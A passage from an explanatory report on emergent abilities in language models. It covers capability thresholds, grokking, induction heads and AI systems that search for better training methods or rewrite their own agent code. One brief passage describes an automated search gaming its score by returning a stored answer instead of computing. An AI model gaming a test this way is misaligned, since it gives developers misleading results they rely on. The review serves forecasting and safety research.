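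All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted many more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though the researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas it would have lasted 69 turns at a constant 99% accuracy per turn.

Accuracy per turn was falling as the task went on, which the simple formula rules out. To find out why, the researchers set the share of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Sinha's team think this happens because a model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after many wrong totals another wrong total seems likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate over 100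 turns of correct history, but mistakes in the record still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3 models trained by RL to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. So a change in training removed a weakness that greater size had not, and it let models complete longer tasks without making each step easier.

The last experiment measured the longest list of words whose values each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not sum four words. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model but reasons before answering, could sum more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

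If mistakes were independent, GPT-5's result would mean one mistake in about 10,000 steps and Claude's one in about 1,900. Both would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, but GPT-5 could handle a list about five times as long. This gap doesn't show a jump over time, because the models came from different companies. It also may not carry over to tasks where each step depends on the last, because a model can't split those into parts as it can when adding up a list.

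Sinha and colleagues also caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for completing long tasks in the real world. Real tasks are often more forgiving, because a worker can notice a mistake and undo it. Learning to correct mistakes may therefore be another source of sudden gains. If a model that succeeds at 99% of steps learned to catch and fix nine in ten of its mistakes, it would do as well as a model that succeeds at 99.9%, and could complete tasks ten times as long. This improvement might look modest on a test of error-checking.

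### Thresholds that survive a smoother measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some jumps that remained under a continuous measure, although Schaeffer's explanation predicts that they should disappear. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests at various points in training. Models with the same pre-training loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

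On eight of the tests, scores rose from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese.

For the two exams, the researchers also looked at the probability that a model gave to the right option, and at the Brier score, where lower is better. Giving each of four options a 25% chance results in a Brier score of 0.75. The models did no better than this until the loss passed the same threshold, so they had not been gradually getting closer to the right answers before it.

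Plotted against loss, scores stayed flat until the threshold and then climbed gradually, rather than jumping straight to mastery. The change would still surprise a forecaster, because nothing in the flat part of the curve shows when it will end.

It is also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes sudden gains on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. That would be a smaller advance than suddenly learning the 57 subjects MMLU covers. It cannot explain the gains on GSM8K, which is not multiple-choice. But GSM8K gives credit only for a correct final answer, and Du and colleagues did not report a continuous measure for it, so Schaeffer's explanation may still apply.

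Other developers can't use the figure of 2.2, because loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Du's team add that larger models may have no further thresholds.

### Luck in the training run

A model's parameters start at random values, and its training text is usually fed in in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Large training runs are expensive, so researchers usually plot only one run at each model size, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

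Zhao and colleagues separated the two by training small models hundreds of times. In one experiment, Transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The team trained 200 models at each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models handling the longer sums well and others failing at them.

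As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. The average result rose much more smoothly, because the share of successful models grew gradually. There was also a true threshold, but it came well before most models succeeded. Single-layer models never managed the longer sums, and successful models appeared abruptly at three layers.

Suppose the chance that a training run produces some ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successively larger model sizes. If a company trains one model at each size, the ability would first appear at the smallest size 10% of the time, at the second 27%, at the third 38% and at the largest 23%. In each case, the company's graph would show a sudden jump, and a competitor using the same methods might see it a generation earlier or later.

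The results still split into two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split.

They found the same pattern with MMLU. Since they could not afford to train large models dozens of times, they took finished Qwen2.5 models and reset the parameters in the last part of each network to random values. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news and exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter models split into a group that scored near zero, because they did not give valid answers, and a group that scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently reached that level at 10%.

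In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that were consistent with two different grammatical rules. Three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored about 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some learned the wrong rule by chance and scored zero, worse than the smaller models.

Loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster across 80 seeds, so a developer watching only the loss could not have told which models had the ability.

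*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to Pythia, a public set of language models, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random moments in training, when a model learned a particular way of using earlier words.

All these models are tiny by current standards. In most of Zhao's experiments, larger models also succeeded more reliably, so luck may matter only for abilities near the limit of what a model can learn. But those are the abilities forecasters most want to know about, and nobody can train a frontier model 80 times to check this.

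### Forecasting an ability

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often researchers can predict performance on a task from the pre-training loss of smaller models. They reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment's set-up could completely alter the trend.

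The other 61% were not all sudden jumps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of how well small trials predict large ones, notes that performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others it falls and then recovers. The figure shows that performance on single tasks is often unpredictable, but it is much weaker evidence of how often performance suddenly improves.

Owen's results suggest that performance on broad benchmarks is easier to predict. Averaging over many tasks is probably one reason. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model goes from complete failure to complete success on each one at a particular amount of compute. If those amounts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold increase in compute, the total score rises steadily by 33 points for every tenfold increase, even though performance on each task jumps.

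A jump in general capability would require sudden improvement on many tasks at once, perhaps because they all depend on the same missing ingredient. Du's result is weak evidence that this can happen, since performance on all four tests started to improve at about the same loss. But two of the tests use the same mathematics problems in different languages, and the other two are similar exams.

One way to forecast when a single ability will appear is to fine-tune small models that lack it, which means giving them extra training on the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a smaller scale than ordinary ones. They varied the amount of extra training data, fitted a formula to how far that starting point moved, and used it to predict when ordinary models would begin to succeed.

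In some cases the team could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, this would give about six months' warning, which could be enough to prepare some safeguards. But the test was easy because the team used four benchmarks on which large models had already succeeded, so they knew the abilities would appear at some scale. The method also requires someone to have thought of the ability in advance and collected examples of it.

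Later research has kept looking for early signals. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) studies reasoning. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies a mechanism inside the network rather than a test score. Its formula uses the amount of text the model processes at each training step to predict when the mechanism forms, and the predictions held across three random seeds.

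*Small-Scale Experiments* also describes a 2025 result that partly supports forecasts based on loss. As long as the pre-training data stay the same, models with equal loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens. But developers keep changing their data, which makes these forecasts less reliable.

Wei's and Schaeffer's teams both accept that loss falls smoothly while scores on particular tasks can rise sharply. They still disagree about whether such a rise reflects a change in the model or only in the score. Recent overviews leave the question open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists emergent abilities among the most interesting effects of scale, but warns that their suddenness is contested and may come from the choice of measure. *Small-Scale Experiments* takes a position between the two teams, arguing that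 well-chosen measures remove some but not all of the irregularity.

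## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

A benchmark score shows whether a model got an answer right, but not how. To find out whether a sudden rise in a score reflects a change in the model itself, researchers have studied networks during training. They track the loss on particular kinds of text and sometimes work out what the parameters compute.

The average loss can hide an abrupt change. Suppose one prediction in 100,000 requires arithmetic, and the loss on those predictions falls from 2.3 to 0.1 when the model learns to add. The average loss falls by only 0.000022, too little to notice on a training curve.

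### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggested that smooth scaling laws consist entirely of jumps like this. In their model, a network learns separate skills, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and it either has a skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, where k is a skill's rank and α is a positive constant:

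share of predictions that use skill k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill, and learning a skill reduces the loss by the same amount on every prediction that uses it. The removable loss is then proportional to the combined share of all the skills still missing. For a network that has learned the first n skills, this gives approximately

removable loss ∝ n^(−α)

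If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, so loss also follows a power law in size. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill only after training on a minimum number of examples of it. The table uses α = 1 and a minimum of 1,000 examples.

| Rank of skill | Share of predictions that use it | Total training examples needed to learn it | Removable loss left afterwards |
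|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1,600 | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 6,600 | 24% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 14,800 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.61% | 164,000 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 16 million | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 1.6 billion | 0.061% |

When a network learns its 100th skill, its remaining loss falls by only about 1%, but it would go from failing to passing a test of that skill alone. From the tenth skill onwards, a hundredfold increase in data lets the network learn ten times as many skills and cuts the removable loss to about a tenth, with no visible steps in the decline.

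To show that a real network can behave like this, the team built 500 puzzles. Each puzzle had its own three positions in a string of 100 binary digits, and the network had to predict whether the sum of the digits at those positions was odd or even. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. With more data or larger networks, the networks solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. Networks failed at each puzzle below a rough threshold of data or size, while the average loss fell smoothly.

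The team designed those puzzles to fit the theory, so ordinary text is a harder test. They measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts. On most, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions use several skills, each of which helps a little, but they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

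They also looked for the skills themselves, by grouping 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions according to how training on each one would change the parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. From largest to smallest, the group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the theory predicted. The measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but supports it only weakly.

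*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. The paper instead proposes a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill triggers learning of the next. If skills depend on one another this way, their frequencies alone do not determine when a network learns them.

If the quantization model is roughly right, a test score rises steadily when the test requires skills that are far apart in the ranking, and suddenly when it depends on one skill or several of similar rank. A developer could also cause a jump by changing the data. In the table, making examples of the 1,000th skill a hundred times more common would reduce the training needed to learn it from 1.6 billion examples to 16 million. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often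 it would help to predict the training text. This may be possible for addition, but is much harder for an ability that nobody knows how to divide into skills.

### Induction heads

One transition in language models is large enough to see in the average loss. It involves attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that let it use earlier words. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. One of their examples was the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, which repeats the name "Dursleys". The model splits this into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When it reaches "urs" for the second time, it can predict the next token as follows:

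1. A head in an early layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so the earlier "leys" carries a record of "urs".
2. An induction head in a later layer searches for a token whose record matches the current token, "urs", and finds "leys".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

These steps work for any tokens, even a repeated random sequence, so the model has learned a general rule rather than a particular phrase. The rule also causes new mistakes. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model predicts "Dursley" again, and its loss on "Potter" is higher than before it learned the rule.

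Olsson's team measured in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts text once it has read more of it. They subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a passage from the loss at the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the difference was less than 0.15. By about 5 billion it was roughly 0.4, which means the model typically gave the right token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. In the rest of training, average loss fell more and more slowly.

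The difference then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, and was about the same in models of very different sizes. The exception was models with only one layer, which never formed induction heads because the two steps need heads in different layers. The researchers then changed the design so that a head could match against the previous token directly, which let a single layer carry out both steps. With this change, one-layer models learned from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

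This is good evidence that a new mechanism caused the improvement in small models. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the improvement. The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. Something else that formed at the same time could have contributed.

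Later experiments examined the transition in simpler settings. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that the loss on an artificial task dropped suddenly to near zero as the circuit formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that parameter changes along only three directions accounted for the new circuit in a simplified Transformer. The time before the circuit appeared grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would roughly quadruple the wait.

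Loss can drop suddenly even when individual parts of the network change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions mostly added up, and their total produced the sharp improvement.

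### Grokking

In another transition, a network memorises its training examples long before it learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *Grokking*, where they trained small Transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. They trained one network to do division on a clock with 97 numbers, using half of all the possible equations. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps, but solved very few of the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to get almost all of them right.

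Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer Transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, and showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. To choose an answer c to the sum a + b, it uses approximately

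score for c = sum over five values of k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which give five cosines. With equal weights, each cosine equals 1 at c = 37, for a total score of 5. At c = 38, the cosines differ and partly cancel, so the score is about −2.

Once the researchers knew this algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They calculated the network's loss using only the five waves (restricted loss) and its loss on the training examples with those waves removed (excluded loss). A network that relies on memory should have high restricted loss and low excluded loss. An epoch in the table below is one pass through the training examples.

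| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general solution therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs while the ordinary losses barely moved. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised solution was still affecting the answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change mainly to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The general solution needs smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised one. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But Power's division experiment used no weight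 decay, so weight decay cannot be the only possible cause of grokking.

Grokking depends heavily on how researchers set up the training. In another of Power's tasks, when the network saw only 25% to 30% of the examples, removing another percentage point lengthened the median time to learn the rule by 40% to 50%. When Nanda's networks had plenty of data, their error on old and new pairs fell together, though still in one sharp drop. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made grokking happen with images, language and molecules, and made it disappear in arithmetic tasks.

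Hidden progress can also happen without memorisation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models saw each training example only once, so they had no fixed set to memorise. They did badly on both training and test examples at first, gradually developed useful internal features, and then suddenly mastered the task. Seeing each example only once is closer to how developers pre-train language models, although the tasks were still artificial.

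### Why thresholds might arise

A task that needs several different skills can have a threshold even if each skill improves gradually. If failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the skills' reliabilities:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Suppose a task needs four skills. A model that is 90% reliable at three of them and 10% reliable at the fourth succeeds about 7% of the time. Raising the fourth skill to 90% raises the success rate to 66%. If the other three were at 30%, the same improvement would raise the success rate only from 0.3% to 2.4%. The last skill to become reliable appears to cause the whole jump, like Yudkowsky's last gear, though the others contributed just as much.

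Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* argues against dismissing all sudden abilities as effects of measurement. The post compares them to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. People often learn which skills a complex task requires only after someone has solved it, which makes the rise hard to forecast. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites some evidence that language models learn component tasks before tasks that combine them.

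Needing several skills can also make progress smoother, depending on how the skills combine. Michaud's team suggested that most predictions use several skills, each of which reduces the loss a little even if the others are missing. Those gains add up, so the loss falls gradually. But when a task fails if any skill is missing, the chance of success is the product of the skills' reliabilities, so success comes late and suddenly. The same new skill could therefore barely change the loss on ordinary text and make a long programming task possible.

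Percolation models give another reason to expect a threshold, even when nothing multiplies. Percolation theory studies how separate parts join into a connected whole. Imagine a very large number of learned facts and procedures, with links between random pairs. Each link lets a model use the two parts together. If each part has c links on average, the share S that belongs to the largest connected group satisfies

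S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so the largest group contains a negligible share of the parts. Above 1, a second solution appears and a single large group forms.

| Average links per part | Share of parts in the largest group | Chance that two random parts connect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
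| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

Below the critical point, a new link usually joins two tiny groups. Near and above that point, new links increasingly join groups that are already large, so the same number of links makes many more combinations possible. If abilities depend on such combinations, many abilities could start to improve at about the same time, which a jump in general capability would require.

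However, the largest group grows from zero as c passes 1, instead of jumping to a large size. This produces a change of slope, similar to the curves Du's team found, which are flat and then rise gradually. A jump between two models would require the second to have many more links than the first. It is also unclear what would count as a part or a link inside a language model, and real skills probably do not connect at random. The mathematics shows that steady learning can have a critical point, but gives no reason to think that point is just beyond today's models.

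Barez and colleagues discuss another explanation, which comes from the theory of how training adjusts parameters. Training can pass near a series of saddle points, where the loss is almost flat in most directions but still falls in a few. The loss falls slowly near each saddle point and quickly once training moves past it. This would produce plateaus and drops even for a single skill, though researchers have not fully established the connection in realistic Transformers.

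### Evidence from language models since 2025

Researchers have begun to look for hidden transitions in how models learn ordinary text, without first choosing an ability to test. POLCA, a method that Barez and colleagues describe, groups training examples whose losses change in similar ways. It revealed sets of examples that a model learned abruptly, with no matching change in the average loss. The quantization model predicts this pattern for some skills, but the result doesn't show that everything a model learns comes in separate units.

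Internal changes have also come before improvements on tasks other than arithmetic. In masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, attention heads that track grammatical relations formed before scores on a grammar test improved. Barez and colleagues report that suppressing these heads delayed the improvement, which is stronger evidence that the heads contributed to it than the order of events alone. In another study they describe, circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was not improving, and its performance then improved rapidly.

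The circuits may keep changing after they form. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes research in which models learning new facts quickly built a rough, inefficient circuit, then refined it while keeping its basic structure. How the model learned changed between these stages, and this could happen without any sudden gain in what it knew.

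Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found an abrupt transition in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it letter by letter on Shakespeare, with five random seeds. Between about epochs 230 and 250, statistics on how regularly real words appeared in its output changed sharply, although the loss curve looked smooth. The average length of the real words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters in the same part of training.

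Hong and Hong's evidence is weaker than the evidence for induction heads. They counted a word as real only if it appeared in the training text, so small improvements in predicting letters could cause much of the change, as in Schaeffer's examples. The number of different real words also grew fastest over a much longer period, from about epoch 250 to 400. They did not examine the network's internal computations, so they cannot tell whether it had developed a new mechanism.

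### From small networks to frontier models

The clearest cases come from networks far smaller than today's largest models, often trained on artificial tasks. Nanda's team could analyse their network because it had one layer and a single rule to learn, and the analysis still took a great deal of manual work. Grokking experiments also differ from pre-training in the amount of data, the number of passes through it and the strength of weight decay. Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown the quantitative results carry over to large-scale pre-training. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce abrupt changes, but not how often this happens in frontier models or how much the changes matter there.

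A transition during training also differs from a threshold across model sizes. Olsson's models with at least two layers formed induction heads after roughly the same amount of text, whatever their size. In large models, this happened 1% to 2% of the way through training. Someone comparing only the finished models would have seen no jump in in-context learning between a medium-sized model and a large one. Users would notice a jump only if the older model's training ended before the transition and the newer model's training continued past it.

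The quantization model links the two kinds of threshold, because a larger model trained on more data gets further down the same list of skills. Michaud's team measured an exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that exponent, if developers used five times as much compute and increased model size and data by a factor of about 2.2 each, the new model would learn about twice as many skills as the old one, but its removable loss would be only 6% lower. Thousands of narrow abilities might appear without any jump in general capability.

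The choice of axis affects how abrupt a change looks. Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent tenfold increases. In Power's division experiment, the rise from little generalisation to almost perfect answers took up the last sixth of an axis running from 1 to a million steps, but it lasted from about 100,000 steps to nearly a million, or around nine-tenths of the training. Similarly, induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a period as long as all the training before it. Even a score that rises in direct proportion to compute, from 1% to 10% to 100% over two tenfold increases, looks flat and then steep on such an axis.

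A logarithmic axis can exaggerate how sudden a change was during one training run, but this objection is weaker for comparisons between successive models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years, so equal distances on the axis represent equal amounts of time. An ability that goes from absent to reliable over one tenfold increase may have improved gradually per unit of compute, but governments and competitors would still have only about 1.4 years to react.

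Internal measures could in principle give some warning, since the general solution in Nanda's network started growing thousands of epochs before the test results improved. But the researchers designed their measures after analysing the finished network, and they could not predict when the improvement would come. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for such early signals has this limitation. Mechanisms can also change during training, so a measure built for one mechanism could miss its replacement. In some models, induction heads turned into a different kind of head that took over most learning from examples.

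## AI systems that find improvements to AI training

In the experiments described so far, people chose how to train each network. Developers now also use AI systems to look for better training methods. Most of these systems repeatedly propose a change, run it, score the result, and keep the change if it helps. Later proposals build on the changes the system has kept.

### When a better score is not a better method

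An automated search improves whatever its score measures. If a developer asks for the fastest program that multiplies two grids of numbers but scores only the speed, the winning program might skip the multiplication and return a stored answer. A developer can prevent this by checking the output, but nobody can fully check a quality like reasoning ability, because any test covers only some of the problems people care about.

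A search also favors changes that scored well by chance. Training the same model with a different random seed changes its score slightly. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a system tries 100 useless changes, the best one will look about 0.025 better than it is. Repeating the most promising trials removes most of this error, but each repeat takes as much compute as a new trial.

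Most searches use small models because trials of large ones take too much time and compute. A system that trains a model in five minutes can run about 100 trials overnight. If each trial took two weeks, 700 of them in a row would take 27 years. But an automated search, like a human researcher, can draw the wrong conclusion from small trials and discard a method with a better scaling exponent. To catch such a method, the system would have to test each change at several sizes. Testing at four sizes, each with ten times the compute of the one before, takes 1,111 times as much compute as the smallest trial alone.

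### Faster code for the same training

These problems are least serious when the system only has to make existing code run faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that searches for better programs. The system keeps a collection of programs and their scores. It shows some of the better ones to Google's Gemini language models, which write modified versions. A smaller Gemini model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but stronger ones. An automatic evaluator then runs and scores each new program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model providing the mutations.

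AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This sped up one of Gemini's kernels (pieces of code that carry out a single operation on a chip) by 23%, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gap between those two figures comes from how little of the training time the kernel used. If a kernel takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

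share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

With a speedup of s = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, the kernel's original share of training time, f, is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

A 1% cut in training time is a compute multiplier of about 1.01. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier examples, that equals about a day and a half of progress. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve's largest published speedup for a language-model kernel was 32.5%, on a version of FlashAttention, which computes how a Transformer uses earlier words.

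The kernel result is strong evidence in one respect, because Google measured the saving while using the new code to train a frontier Gemini model. Gemini also powers AlphaEvolve, so an AI system made its own successor cheaper to train. The gain was small, probably because engineers had already worked hard on the same code.

Other companies have reported larger gains. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used it to train and run models that predict the forces between atoms roughly four times faster. These companies may have started from less optimised code than Google did. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

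AlphaEvolve may do more to speed up research than to make any one model more efficient. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the system had cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

### A learning rule that people did not write

A faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time, whereas a better learning rule could help the model learn more from each operation. In reinforcement learning, researchers normally write the rule that turns experience into changes to the model. DeepSeek's team, for example, wrote one that scores each attempt against the others on the same problem. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) instead used an automated process, DiscoRL, to find the rule.

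The process has two loops. In the inner loop, a population of agents learns to play many games using the current rule. The outer loop adjusts the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward. Under the rule, each agent also makes predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance. The researchers found that some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, or how undecided the agent would be about its later moves.

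The team developed one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the research, gives Disco57's average score on those games as 13.86, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's result. The average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, and it was higher than that of any earlier rule written by people. Success on new games is better evidence, because the search had used the Atari games. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which the search had not used. The team developed a second rule, Disco103, on a more varied set of environments, and it was stronger still.

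DiscoRL is the best example here of an automated search finding a general method instead of tuning an existing one. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may lead the design of RL algorithms in future. All of these tests were games, however, so they do not show how much compute such a rule would save in training a language model. The same approach might work on mathematics and programming problems, which also have checkable answers, but each adjustment of the rule would require training language models rather than small game-playing agents.

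### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve and DiscoRL both leave the searching system unchanged. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

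Their system improves a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It starts with a single, deliberately simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
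4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent's new features included better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs.

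Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It did worse, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. A version that always built on the latest agent also did worse. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped because some of their features became useful only later.

The gains came from changes to the code around the language model, whose parameters stayed frozen throughout. The agent could therefore get more out of the model's existing abilities, but it did not make training more efficient. The starting agent was also simple, so it had plenty of room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that such agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left that to future work because of the cost and complexity.

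The system also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants does. The original system also used fixed rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure that produces the changes. That removes one limit on self-improvement, but retraining the underlying model is far more expensive.

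### Agents that tune training runs

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent changes how a model is trained. The agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. Fortune (2026) reported that in two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

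If the gains multiplied, each improvement contributed about half a percent. An 11% speedup of a frontier training run would equal about two weeks of progress at fifteenfold growth a year. That would be a good result for two days of unattended work, but far from a jump in capabilities. Karpathy did not test whether the gain holds at frontier scale.

Some of the improvements may work only in short trials. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a session of ten and a half hours that reduced the prediction error by 2.82%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. A smaller batch allows more adjustments in a five-minute trial, but a weeks-long run may not need them. The agent also found that one group of parameters lacked regularisation, a common way to keep parameters from growing too large. Skilled researchers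 had maintained the code for months without fixing this, and the fix is more likely than the smaller batch to be useful elsewhere.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used a similar loop to improve the post-training (training after pre-training) of a much larger model, a 30-billion-parameter one from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. They entered the result in a public logic-puzzle competition where all contestants started from the same model. People wrote and checked the initial training code but did not intervene after that.

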